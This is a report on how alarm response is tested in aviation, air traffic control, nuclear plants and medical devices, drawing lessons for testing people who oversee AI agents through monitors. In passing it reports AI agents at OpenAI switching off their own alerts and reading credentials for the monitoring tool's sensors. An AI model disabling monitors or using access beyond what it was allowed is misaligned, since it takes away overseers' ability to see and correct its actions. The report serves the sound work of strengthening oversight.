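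Ignoring the alarms was a sensible choice in this experiment. The students earned two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, and they could spend the time they saved on the other task. If p is the share of alerts that are true, it pays to respond to an alert that one cannot check when

cost of a miss / cost of a needless response > (1 − p) / p

If a miss and a needless response are equally bad, responding is worthwhile only when more than half of the alerts are true. If one alert in twelve is true, responding is worthwhile when a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a needless response. Many safety warnings easily meet that condition. A test that pays or scores participants therefore has to penalize misses in proportion to the harm they would cause in real use, or it will train people to ignore warnings.

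#### Air traffic controllers

Some accounts partly blame the cry-wolf effect for aircraft collisions, according to *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009). The team looked for the effect in real conflict alerts, which warn a controller that two aircraft are about to come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US facilities and recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course and how long the controller took to respond. Of these alerts, 47% were false. But the facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. The controllers often acted before the alert went off.

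*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a larger count by the US Federal Aviation Administration, helps explain this. It covered 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings from 22 facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts in en-route airspace and 44% of those nearer airports, yet none of these cases led to an operational error. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. The researchers estimate that 81% to 87% of the conflict alerts were nuisance alerts, which were correct by the software's rules but gave the controller no useful information.

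The most convincing explanation for why the laboratory effect did not appear in the field is that controllers can see the aircraft on radar, so they don't have to decide whether to trust the alert. Manzey and colleagues found that the cry-wolf effect was much smaller when participants could check alarms against other data, even when checking took more effort. Additional tasks did affect the result, however. Another possible reason is that controllers have far more to lose from a miss than students playing for points.

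The effect may also be weak at the false-alarm rate in the field study, where a little over half of the alerts were true. Manzey and colleagues cite earlier laboratory work by Getty and colleagues, in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true and slowed down when only 25% were. Real systems can produce a much higher share of false alarms. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system to be false. With only five facilities to compare, Wickens and colleagues could also have missed a modest effect.

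Simulator studies of driving also disagree about whether drivers follow warnings less as the false-alarm rate rises. In one of the experiments in a later paper, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, drivers ignored warnings from a system that gave false alarms, whether its overall reliability was high or low.

For AI oversight, much depends on whether the overseer can check an alert independently. An overseer who is already following an agent's work when a monitor flags it is in a similar position to a controller, while one who is paged at night about an agent they have never seen is closer to Manzey's students, at least until they open the logs. A test should give overseers the same logs, tools and competing tasks as the job does, because access to the logs doesn't help if they have no time to read them.

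The test also needs both a realistic share of false alerts and a realistic number of them. The West African system produced about one alert a day, nearly all of them false. The monitor in the earlier example sends 109 a day, about 100 of them false. The person overseeing the monitor has more reason to trust any single alert but much less time to check it.

The way controllers work suggests that an overseer may pause the agent before an alert. A test that counts only actions taken after the alert would record this as a miss, so the log should begin well before the alert.

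### Unheard alarms

Sound suits urgent warnings because people can hear it while looking elsewhere. But a person who is busy enough may not notice a clearly audible alarm, a failure known as inattentional deafness. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* (2014), Dehais and colleagues asked 28 pilots to make two landings in a flight simulator. An alarm signalling a problem with the landing gear went off during both (Université Laval, *Des pilotes durs d'oreille*, 2014). All 28 pilots noticed it in calm conditions. When they were dealing with windshear, a sudden change in the wind, 11 of them (39%) failed to report it or react appropriately. With so few pilots, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 58%.

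The order of the landings made a large difference. Only three of the 11 pilots who missed the alarm had flown the calm landing first. For the other eight, the alarm first sounded during the windshear landing. If half of the pilots flew each order, the miss rates were about 21% for those who had already heard the alarm and 57% for those who had not. A test that begins with a demonstration of the alarm could therefore make overseers look much better at noticing it than they would be in a real emergency. If overseers rarely hear the alarm at work, the test should not play it to them shortly beforehand.

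The problem also occurs in simpler tasks. *The role of cognitive and perceptual loads in inattentional deafness* reports an experiment in which 20 people guided one or two aircraft in a simplified air traffic control task while watching either 7 or 21 others. They also had to report an alarm, an unusual tone that made up a fifth of the tones they heard. They failed to report about 29% of the alarms, even though they knew to expect them.

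Researchers agree less about what kind of load causes the deafness. According to *The unnoticed zoo*, Macdonald and Lavie found that 21 of 28 people reported an unexpected tone during an easy visual task and only seven did during a harder one. Murphy and colleagues found no such effect in four experiments that used sounds throughout. A demanding visual task may hide a sound more easily than a demanding listening task does, but stress and mental effort could also matter. The windshear landing involved all of these, so it can't show which was responsible.

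A tester does not have to resolve this if the test uses the job's real screens and tasks. It is important that the warning arrives during the overseer's hardest task, such as handling another incident. It should come through the same speaker or phone they would have at work. The simulator results suggest that some pilots who fail to respond to an alarm never become aware of the sound, rather than deciding to ignore it, as the usual explanation holds, so stricter instructions to obey alarms would not help them.

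### Reliable automation

An overseer may also stop checking because the system has worked well so far. Researchers call this complacency, and it is closely related to automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They also found that both errors affect experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove them.

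An overseer may check a reliable agent carefully when they have nothing else to do, but barely glance at it when they have a report due in an hour. A test that leaves out the overseer's other duties would therefore remove the condition that produces complacency.

In the chemical plant experiment, people relied heavily on the absence of an alarm. The alarm system also missed some faulty products and showed a green light for them. In the group where half of the alarms were true, about one green light in seven was wrong, yet nobody intervened on more than a tenth of the green lights. They had no other information about the product, so relying on the light was reasonable. Such reliance becomes complacency when a person could check and does not. An overseer who is supposed to catch what the monitor misses has to decide whether to check every time the monitor gives no warning.

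Complacency takes time to build up, so in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after people had repeatedly seen the automation work correctly. They compared failures where the system gave wrong advice, which expose automation bias, with failures where it gave no advice, which expose complacency. A test of AI oversight could similarly have an agent complete a long series of tasks correctly before it takes a dangerous step. The agent could describe that step as safe in half of the sessions and take it without comment in the other half.

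Each participant can experience a first failure only once. Afterwards, they know the system can go wrong and will probably watch more closely. A session with ten hazards would mostly measure how people behave after that first failure, so the tester needs more participants rather than more hazards for each. The agent's record should also be realistic. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats the effect of varying reliability on complacency as an established finding, so an agent that fails at random throughout the practice session would not prepare people in the same way as one that works for weeks without trouble.

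### Alarm floods

A single fault can set off many alarms within minutes, most of them reporting its consequences. One example is the explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by Britain's safety regulator, lists an excessive number of alarms among the problems and says this made the operators' response less effective. The displays also gave operators no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

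During an alarm flood, even an attentive overseer who judges every alarm correctly can miss warnings, because there isn't enough time to answer them all. If an overseer needs 20 seconds to read an alert and decide what to do, 109 alerts take about 36 minutes, which is manageable over a working day. But if 60 of them arrive in ten minutes, one every ten seconds, an overseer who handles them in order falls ten seconds further behind with each one. If each alert must be answered within five minutes, the overseer answers the first 29 in time and misses the other 31, including any true warnings among them.

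An overseer who can see which alerts are most serious may pick out the right one early instead of working through them in order. But that depends on the display, and sorting the alerts also takes time. Many different sounds at once may make matters worse. For *Busy and confused?*, researchers had 60 people listen for tones during a simulated flying task. They varied both the mental load and the number of different tones, because earlier evidence suggested that each could prevent people from reacting.

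AI agents could easily produce floods of alerts. If a company runs hundreds of copies of the same agent, one bad update might cause all of them to trip the same monitor at about the same time. The average number of alerts per day would not reveal such a burst. A test should therefore include at least one burst from a single cause, at the fastest rate the monitor could plausibly produce. The tester should put a true warning about an unrelated problem near the end of the burst, where an overseer is most likely to reach it too late or dismiss it as another alert from the same cause.

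## How aircraft alerts are tested before approval

Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show regulators that the crew will notice and understand the cockpit's alerts. Aviation probably has the most developed procedure for showing this. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe.

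The US rule took effect in January 2011, and its full text is in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*. EASA has a rule in nearly the same words. An alert must give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and decide what to do, if anything. It must be "readily and easily detectable and intelligible" under all foreseeable operating conditions, including when several alerts go off together. Manufacturers have to rank alerts by urgency:

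| Level | What the crew must do | Colour | Senses the alert must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice immediately and respond immediately | Red | At least two |
| Caution | Notice immediately and respond afterwards | Amber or yellow | At least two |
| Advisory | Be aware, and possibly respond later | Any except red or green | Normally one |

Alerts that use two senses usually combine a light and a sound, though a vibration can replace either. A pilot looking out of the window may miss a light, and the landing-gear experiment described earlier showed that busy pilots can miss a clearly audible alarm.

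The rule also requires a way for pilots to silence a faulty alert that interferes with flying. The control must not be so easy to reach that pilots use it by reflex, and the cockpit must show clearly that the alert is off. A monitor for AI agents could likewise show on the overseer's screen when an alert is off. This would have been useful at OpenAI, where agents switched off alerts themselves.

The rule sets no response time in seconds and no maximum miss rate. Manufacturers and regulators have to agree on what evidence is good enough for each aircraft.

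### Showing that a design complies

The FAA's advisory circular *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) describes one acceptable way to show compliance, but manufacturers may propose others. They normally start with a certification plan, which explains how they will demonstrate compliance and record, track and resolve any problems. The FAA recommends discussing the plan early and pointing out anything unusual in the design, so that officials can concentrate on it.

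The manufacturer then assesses each alert separately. Pilots must be able to see, hear or feel it, and it should lead them to the right procedure. It should not go off when nothing is wrong, or in phases of flight, such as takeoff, when it would be a dangerous distraction. The manufacturer also assesses workload and how the alert might confuse the crew or cause them to make errors.

The next step is to assess the alerts in combination, across the phases of flight and in representative conditions. Nobody can try every combination, because 100 alerts can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The FAA says a manufacturer that adds a new sound to an older aircraft may have to demonstrate "any likely combination of simultaneous alerts", but it is difficult to know which combinations are likely.

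Manufacturers must also consider how the alerting system can fail, including a single fault that disables both a piece of equipment and the alert about it. AI systems have a similar weakness. For example, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

Much of this testing takes place in simulators, which let crews experience failures that would be too dangerous to create in the air. The simulator must represent the real flight deck, and the more the manufacturer wants a result to count towards approval, the more realistic the simulator must be. The FAA also wants a representative group of pilots with varied backgrounds and expertise.

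### Evaluations and tests

Aviation regulators distinguish evaluations from tests. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), a circular on a broader rule called 25.1302, explains the difference. In an evaluation, the manufacturer tries out the design and sends the FAA a report. The equipment may be a mock-up or an unfinished version, and usually no official is present. In a test, the equipment must match the design the manufacturer wants approved, and an official attends.

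Evaluations help find problems while they are still easy to fix. They can contribute to approval of an alerting system, but the FAA does not accept them as complete proof. The same distinction would help with AI oversight. A company that runs a drill with a prototype monitor and a simplified console has carried out an evaluation, and it shouldn't present the result as evidence that the deployed system works.

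For simple changes, the FAA may accept drawings, calculations or a statement that the new design resembles an approved one. It expects stronger evidence for designs that are novel, complex or closely connected to other systems. It also warns that two features approved on separate aircraft may be incompatible on the same flight deck.

Regulators have disagreed about when to do this testing. EASA did most of its checking during development, while the FAA preferred to keep the right to evaluate the finished system. In extreme cases, approval could depend on a single exercise at the end, which leaves little opportunity to fix a problem and check that the fix works. In 2022, the US, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities agreed that relying on one late exercise is generally unacceptable. Their joint guidance is *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew*, from their working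 group, the Certification Authorities for Large Transport Aircraft (CATA).

### Running a scenario

The most realistic of these assessments use scenarios, and EASA's *CS-25 Amdt 28*, an amendment to the European rules for large aeroplanes, gives detailed instructions for them. A crew makes a realistic flight that includes an event such as a system failure, bad weather or an unexpected request from air traffic control. The designers choose events likely to bring out errors or misunderstandings. They write down beforehand what they expect the crew to do and hold a dry run to check that the scenario is realistic.

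The crew know the schedule but must not know which failures are coming. The organisers tell them that the purpose is to assess the flight deck, not the pilots. During the flight, observers record errors, hesitation, odd strategies and what the pilots say aloud, but do not intervene. Cameras film the crew and the displays.

Afterwards, an observer interviews the crew about what they intended and why, without suggesting answers. The interview can help distinguish a pilot who never perceived an alert from one who judged it unimportant. CATA also mentions eye tracking and response times as ways to collect data. According to EASA, questionnaires are never enough by themselves, because crews are not necessarily aware of all their errors. Workload ratings aren't enough either, since a crew could find the workload comfortable because they had missed an alert.

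The manufacturer then analyses every problem that appears to come from the design. For each error, it examines what happened, whether anyone noticed and corrected it, what caused it, and whether the simulator could have distorted the result. The manufacturer has to decide whether to change the design, the procedures or the training, or to do nothing. This analysis is more useful than a pass or fail, because an error that the crew corrected in time may still reveal a serious weakness.

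EASA recommends a "sterile environment", without outside noise or interruptions. This could mislead someone designing a test of AI oversight, because it excludes only disturbances that don't belong to the simulated flight, such as visitors talking behind the pilots. Radio calls from air traffic control stay in. A test of AI oversight should likewise include chat messages and questions from colleagues, because they are part of the overseer's job.

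### Which pilots take part

*Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, gives the most detailed advice on choosing participants. GAMA recommends three to five flight crews, including any crew from the regulator, and more than three when the design is especially novel or complex. The regulators rule out using a single crew because people vary too much, and CATA encourages manufacturers to use as many crews as practicable. Five crews may well expose a confusing alert, but they are far too few to show that the miss rate is low.

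To study only one pilot's response, testers can fill the other seat with a "confederate", a pilot who knows the script and plays the same part in every session. A test of AI oversight could use a confederate as the overseer's colleague or manager, so that every participant faces the same questions and interruptions.

For certification tests, GAMA ranks operational pilots first as participants, typically people who fly for airlines. The manufacturer's customer-support pilots come next, followed by the pilots who check newly built aircraft, preferably those who have flown for an operator. The test pilots who help develop the aircraft rank last, although they often rank first for early evaluations. They are good at finding faults, but they know far more about the design than its eventual users do. Anyone who helped develop the design or write the scenarios should not be a participant.

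GAMA recommends including some pilots who have barely enough flying hours to operate the aircraft and, where practical, others with more than 3,000. In AI oversight, the engineers who built the monitor are like the development test pilots, and the on-call staff are like the airline pilots. Tests should include both the newest and the most experienced person on the on-call rota.

Participants need enough training to rule out unfamiliarity with the equipment as a cause of their errors. But if the instructor dwells on one failure alert, the crew may expect that failure during the test. The landing-gear experiment suggests this effect can be large.

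GAMA's advice is not binding, and it comes from an industry with an interest in keeping tests affordable. A Boeing employee chairs the working group that wrote it. The paper accepts that cost, confidentiality and availability will limit the choice of pilots, and allows company pilots to stand in when operational pilots are unavailable, normally with the regulator's approval. Still, its order of preference for choosing pilots is sensible and makes any departure from the ideal easy to see.

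### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing tested how pilots responded to a dangerous 737 MAX malfunction in a simulator and concluded that crews could handle it. The malfunction later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, examines what went wrong with the safety assessment.

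The aircraft had a new software function called MCAS. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. Boeing knew that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, but assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and immediately counter it with the normal controls. It also assumed that if the movement continued, pilots would follow a memorised procedure that includes cutting off the stabilizer's electric motor with two switches.

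FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. Partly because of them, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determined how much protection the design needed, so misjudging how pilots would behave could also leave the design with too little protection.

To check the hazard, Boeing had pilots fly an engineering simulator in which the stabilizer moved as MCAS would move it. The pilots felt the control column become heavier, saw the trim wheel turning and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing wanted to study how pilots responded to this movement whatever its cause, so it did not simulate any of the faults that could activate MCAS.

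On both accident flights, the cause was a false reading from one of the sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. The false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a possible stall, and triggered messages that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. MCAS acted only after the crew had retracted the flaps, when the column was already shaking. The Daily Herald quotes Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety: "That's the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator".

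The crews responded in different ways:

- On Lion Air flight 610, on October 29, 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes or so. The pilots countered it each time with the electric trim switches, but not fully at the end. All 189 people on board died.
- On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on March 10, 2019, the pilots discussed the cutoff switches and apparently used them. The stabilizer was still set for nose-down flight, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.
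- A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight, with the same fault. The captain used the cutoff switches, turned the motor back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. They landed safely.

According to the NTSB, none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. One crew still landed safely, and a simulator trial with only that crew might have looked like a pass, which is a good reason to test more than one.

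All three crews noticed the nose-down movement and countered it, and at least two thought of the cutoff switches. They struggled to work out what was happening and what to do first while other alerts distracted them. A test that measured only whether they noticed the movement would have missed this difficulty.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reconsider its assumptions about pilots in light of every alert that a failure could produce, to require the same of other manufacturers, and to notify foreign regulators. It also called for better methods of checking such assumptions, rules requiring their use, and cockpit systems that show crews which action is most urgent. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that methods for determining and validating human responses to failures needed improvement.

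Boeing could have used a finished aircraft with an official watching and still reached the wrong conclusion if the scenario left out the other alerts.

### Changes since the accidents

EASA has responded in two ways. The first addresses the hazard assessment, where Boeing's assumptions went wrong. The International Federation of Airworthiness' *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments* summarises an EASA memorandum that gives manufacturers a structured method for validating their assumptions about crews. The method covers how pilots recognise a failure and work out its cause, which Boeing's simulator runs had made too easy.

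In *Analysis of occurrence reports and determination of possible unsafe conditions* (2023), a proposal it has since issued in final form, EASA acknowledges that experience after approval may show some accepted assumptions to be wrong. Manufacturers should therefore compare reports from real flights and training with the pilot behaviour they assumed at certification. If pilots behave differently, the manufacturer has to find out why and whether the difference is dangerous.

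The FAA agreed to the 2022 joint guidance, although work on it began in spring 2018, before the first crash. The FAA also commissioned *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), which researched how crews respond to failures. But when GAMA listed the relevant guidance in December 2025, the FAA's circular on 25.1302 was still the 2013 version.

Industry groups have filled some of the gaps. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists a 2023 review of the MAX recommendations, a 2024 method for predicting crew errors and the 2025 paper on choosing pilots. The *WG-63 SG-2* page from EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, lists a draft report on human behaviour in hazard assessments, with a target date of June 30, 2026.

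Most of these changes are non-binding guidance. They make it harder for a manufacturer to leave its assumptions about pilots unexamined, but there is still no fixed limit on the share of alerts a crew may miss.

### What carries over to AI oversight

The most useful lesson from the 737 MAX is that a test should start with the underlying failure and let all of its effects reach the overseer. A test that only pages an on-call engineer about an agent reading secrets would repeat Boeing's mistake of testing one effect in isolation. In a real incident, the same agent might also slow down a service, trigger a cost alarm and prompt worried messages from colleagues. Testing the security alert alone would leave out distractions like the service outage that occupied OpenAI's responders on July 5. Starting from the failure also makes it easier to choose among thousands of alert combinations, because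 the failure determines which alerts occur together.

The scenario method also carries over well to AI safety warnings. It uses secret scenarios, written expectations, representative users, silent observers and a careful interview, none of which depends on aircraft. A company could run a basic version with its own on-call staff in an afternoon.

The FAA lets manufacturers assume that crews are qualified and have trained on the equipment. This is reasonable for pilots, whose licences and regular checks guarantee a certain standard, but there is no comparable licence for overseeing AI agents. A good result in a test of AI warnings therefore applies only to people with training and experience like the participants', and the organisation has to specify that training and keep providing it.

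An aircraft test also covers a fixed design, whereas a company may change its AI model, its monitor or the wording of its alerts every few weeks. Each change could make earlier results out of date, but repeating the full test every time would be impractical. The FAA's criteria of novelty, complexity and integration are a reasonable way to decide how much to repeat. Rewording one alert may need only a short evaluation with a few overseers. A new model that triples the number of alerts changes the overseer's workload, so it needs a new test.

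Aircraft manufacturers can list most of the failures that matter and write a checklist for each. AI agents can cause harm in ways that nobody has listed, and some agents may interfere with the monitoring. Overseers therefore need a general response, such as pausing the run, and the test should include some behaviour that their training did not cover. Even a complete list would not be enough, because a listed hazard can still be misjudged, as when Boeing listed the right hazard but was wrong about how it would appear to the pilots.

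Finally, pilots in a simulator have good reason to expect trouble. An overseer may handle a hundred false alerts in a day before a true one arrives, and a short session full of emergencies cannot show how they would respond to that one. Aviation's method shows well whether people can understand an alert and choose the right action under pressure, but it provides much weaker evidence about whether they will still be paying attention after weeks without a problem.

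## How alarms are tested in nuclear control rooms, hospitals and process plants

Nuclear regulators want whole crews to handle simulated emergencies, and medical-device regulators want individual users to work with a device without making dangerous mistakes. Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, mostly count alarms and try to keep the number low enough for an operator to handle. The three procedures differ on most of the points that matter in designing a test:

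| | Nuclear control rooms | Medical devices | Process plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Full crews of licensed operators | At least 15 people from each user group | None; the log covers whoever is on duty |
| Setting | Simulator of the whole control room | Usually a simulated ward or home | The working plant |
| Load | Busy, quiet and suddenly changing periods | Distractions, other tasks and several alarms, where relevant | Whatever the plant produces |
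| Measurements | State of the plant, crew actions, understanding, workload | Errors, near misses, understanding | Alarms per operator per period |
| Pass | Crews meet the criteria set in advance | No serious error that a better design could prevent | Alarm rates stay within the targets |

### Sampling scenarios for nuclear control rooms

A company that wants approval for a new US control room must show that a crew can run the plant safely from it. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls the final demonstration integrated system validation, because it tests the equipment, software, procedures and people together. The method is in the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711). Revision 3, from 2012, is the latest on the NRC's web page for the guide, and guidelines on control-room displays by O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) still refer to it.

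A control room can have thousands of displays and controls, so the NRC asks for a sample of scenarios that vary in three ways:

- the state of the plant, including normal running, faulty instruments, lost alarms and serious accidents
- the crew's tasks, including watching an automatic system, starting a safety system by hand and diagnosing a problem that the written procedures don't fully cover
- circumstances that make errors more likely, including high workload, night shifts, noise and poor lighting.

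One scenario can cover several of these at once. The sample must include every human action that the plant's risk analysis identifies as important.

The NRC also wants scenarios in which the workload changes suddenly, such as when many signals arrive after a quiet period or when a long busy period ends. Both could matter in AI oversight. An overseer may be slow to react to the first alert in three hours, or may relax after stopping one agent while a second is still causing harm.

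The guide's example of a hard diagnosis is a leak from a reactor's radioactive water circuit into its clean one. Radiation on the clean side normally reveals the leak. If the radiation detectors have failed, the crew see only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. In a comparable AI scenario, an agent would steal credentials while the monitor that normally detects such theft is down. The overseer might see only a slow service and some odd network traffic.

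The NRC warns companies against favouring scenarios that are easy to run, familiar from textbooks or likely to go well. A company choosing its own AI incidents to test would face the same temptation. Before anyone writes a scenario, the company can list the conditions the tests should cover, so that gaps are easy to see.

### Nuclear crews and pass criteria

The participants are licensed operators, and the crews tested include the smallest the plant would run on a shift. The NRC excludes members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews selected for their skill. The team running the test may work for the same company as the designers but must never have worked on the design. Training should bring the crews to a stable level of performance without rehearsing the test scenarios.

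The simulator reproduces the whole control room, including displays that aren't needed for any scenario, because they can affect how people use the displays beside them. It also reproduces lighting, temperature, data delays and the noise of computers and air conditioning. A test of AI oversight should likewise include dashboards that aren't needed for any of its scenarios.

Usually only a few crews take part, so assigning scenarios at random could give one crew most of the easy ones. The NRC therefore prefers to balance the scenarios across crews. The order also varies, so that an easy scenario doesn't always come first.

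Each measure needs a criterion before the test starts. The company must also state whether a measure decides if the design passes or only helps to explain what happened. The NRC recognises four bases for a criterion:

| Basis | Where the criterion comes from | Possible example for AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Engineering analysis | The responder decides to pause within the time budget |
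| Benchmark | One existing system that is acceptable | No more misses than with the present console |
| Norm | Many earlier systems | A miss rate typical of similar companies |
| Expert judgement | Specialists in the subject | Experienced responders consider the diagnosis adequate |

For AI warnings, a requirement is the strongest of these criteria because it is based on the time left before harm. A benchmark shows only that a new system is no worse than the old one, which may have been poor. A norm is hard to establish while so few companies publish results.

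If the company submits its plan before the trials, the plan must contain the detailed scenarios, measures and criteria. The NRC rejects plans that only promise to develop them later. Its staff may also watch the trials. Afterwards, someone other than the original analysts checks the analysis, and the company must resolve every failure on a pass/fail measure before accepting the design. It must also allow a margin, because performance may vary more at work than in the test. If the time budget is 36 minutes, as in one of the Hugging Face examples, a slowest response of 35 minutes leaves too little margin.

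A company that copied this procedure unchanged would probably start the test with the people who oversee its AI already at the console, which leaves out the time a warning takes to reach them. A nuclear crew is already in the control room, and its main job is to watch the plant, but an on-call engineer may be asleep or in a meeting when the warning arrives.

The simulator also depends on an accurate model of the plant. No comparable model predicts what an AI agent will do, so the tester has to use recordings of agents or run real ones in a closed environment.

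The NRC also acknowledges that a test may contain no conflict between productivity and safety. A crew loses nothing by shutting down a simulated reactor, whereas a researcher who pauses a real training run may lose days of work. Without that pressure, a test will probably overestimate how well overseers respond to warnings.

The NRC doesn't expect plants to repeat the full validation periodically, but it calls for validation when a modification may change the crew's tasks or workload. Many updates to an AI monitor would meet that condition.

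### Usability tests of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants manufacturers to identify a device's critical tasks, meaning those in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Responding to an infusion pump alarm could be one. As in aviation, the manufacturer improves the design through early evaluations, then tests the final version.

The FDA published the current edition of its guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), in August, the first revision since 2016. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the revision updates definitions and documentation but leaves the core expectations for testing unchanged. The international usability standard, IEC 62366-1 (2015, amended 2020), describes a similar process. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, lists the 2015 standard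 among those the FDA recognises.

The customary figure of 15 test users comes from the FDA, whose 2016 guidance recommends at least that many from each distinct user group. IEC 62366-1 sets no minimum. Groups are distinct if they perform different tasks or differ in ways likely to affect how they use the device, as nurses and patients at home do. A company that pages both security staff and researchers about AI agents might therefore need 30 participants, more than many on-call teams have. Like aviation's five crews, 15 people are too few to show that misses are rare.

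The FDA normally excludes the manufacturer's employees from taking part in tests, to avoid bias. It makes an exception where all the users are employees, which would cover an AI company whose staff oversee its agents.

Test conditions should include dim lighting, distractions, other tasks and several simultaneous alarms if these could affect use. Participants work without help and don't think aloud, because people don't normally narrate their work. They receive the same training as real users, then wait before the test. An hour may be enough, but a wait of days is better if forgetting could cause harm.

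Tests should also give participants as many attempts as they would get in real use. The FDA recommends a single session with an over-the-counter defibrillator, since a second attempt would be irrelevant in a real emergency. An overseer may likewise get only one chance to respond to a severe AI warning.

#### Finding the cause of every error

The manufacturer defines success for each task beforehand. Observers record errors, near misses, repeated attempts and signs of confusion. They time only the tasks that the manufacturer has identified as time-critical. An interviewer then asks the participant how each error happened. The interview can also reveal problems that caused no error, because participants may point to something that nearly misled them.

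The results should show no errors that could cause serious harm and that a design change could prevent. There is no passing percentage, so if one participant in 15 fails a critical task, the manufacturer can't dismiss this as a 93% success rate. It has to find the root cause and reduce the risk if practical. If it proposes more training or clearer instructions, it needs new test data showing that they work. It must also explain why it can't reasonably reduce any remaining risk further and why the device's benefits outweigh that risk.

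This approach would suit AI warnings well. Suppose one of 15 overseers closes a true warning because its first line is the same as a routine alert's. The company could not identify that cause from the 93% hit rate alone. If it knew the cause, it could change the line and test it again with different people.

#### When the algorithm changes but the screen does not

At a public briefing in July 2026 on FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the agency's staff discussed software that detects lesions in the gut. If a company improves the detection algorithm without changing the interface, the users or the way they use the software, the human factors section of its submission needs only a conclusion and a short summary. The FDA's submission categories determine what a company sends to the agency, not how it should test a device,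 and an AI company that used the same reasoning to decide when to retest could make a serious mistake.

A new algorithm can change an overseer's work even when the screen stays the same. Suppose an update to the monitor in the earlier example raises its detection rate from 90% to 95%, but also raises the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags from 1% to 3%. The overseer then receives about 309 alerts a day instead of 109, and the share that are true falls from 8% to 3%. If the overseer's response rate drops from 80% to 70% as a result, overall protection falls from 72% to about 67%. The company would have to test the overseer again to detect this drop.

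### Replacing hospital alarm melodies

A separate standard, IEC 60601-1-8, covers alarm systems in medical electrical equipment. The current version, IEC (2020), combines the 2006 text with amendments from 2012 and 2020. The older sounds included short melodies for different kinds of problem, such as trouble with a patient's heart or breathing. A nurse could in principle tell what was wrong without looking at a screen, but people found the melodies hard to learn and remember.

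The psychologist Judy Edworthy led a project to find better alarm sounds. *The Design and Testing of Novel IEC 60601-1-8 Audible Alarms* describes four candidate sets, each with a sound for each of the eight functions in the standard. In one set, the sounds imitated the rhythm of words, so the "cardiovascular" alarm had six pulses with stresses on the first and fourth. Another used auditory icons, real-world sounds that serve as metaphors, such as a heartbeat for the cardiovascular alarm.

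The researchers tested how well listeners could identify each alarm and how well they could tell where it was coming from. With one exception, the new sets did better than the melodies on both tests. Listeners recognised the auditory icons most easily.

In 2018, Richard McNeer and colleagues published a more realistic test with 20 anaesthesia providers in a simulated intensive care unit. One group heard the melodies and the other heard the icons. After a brief introduction, the participants used a tablet to identify alarms during the simulation. The icon group identified 88% of alarms correctly and took about 12 seconds, while the melody group identified 43% and took about 15 seconds. The 2020 amendment added the new sounds to the standard. By then the melodies had been in use for over a decade, although a test with a few dozen people could have exposed the problem before anyone adopted them.

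If a severe AI warning makes the same sound as an ordinary chat message, an overseer has to look at the screen to tell them apart. These experiments are a good reason to give severe warnings a distinctive sound and to check that overseers know what it means. But the participants knew that alarms were coming and that they had to identify them, so the results don't show whether a busy person would notice the sounds unprompted. Someone can also recognise an alarm and still respond incorrectly, as OpenAI's decision on June 27 showed.

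### Alarm limits in process plants

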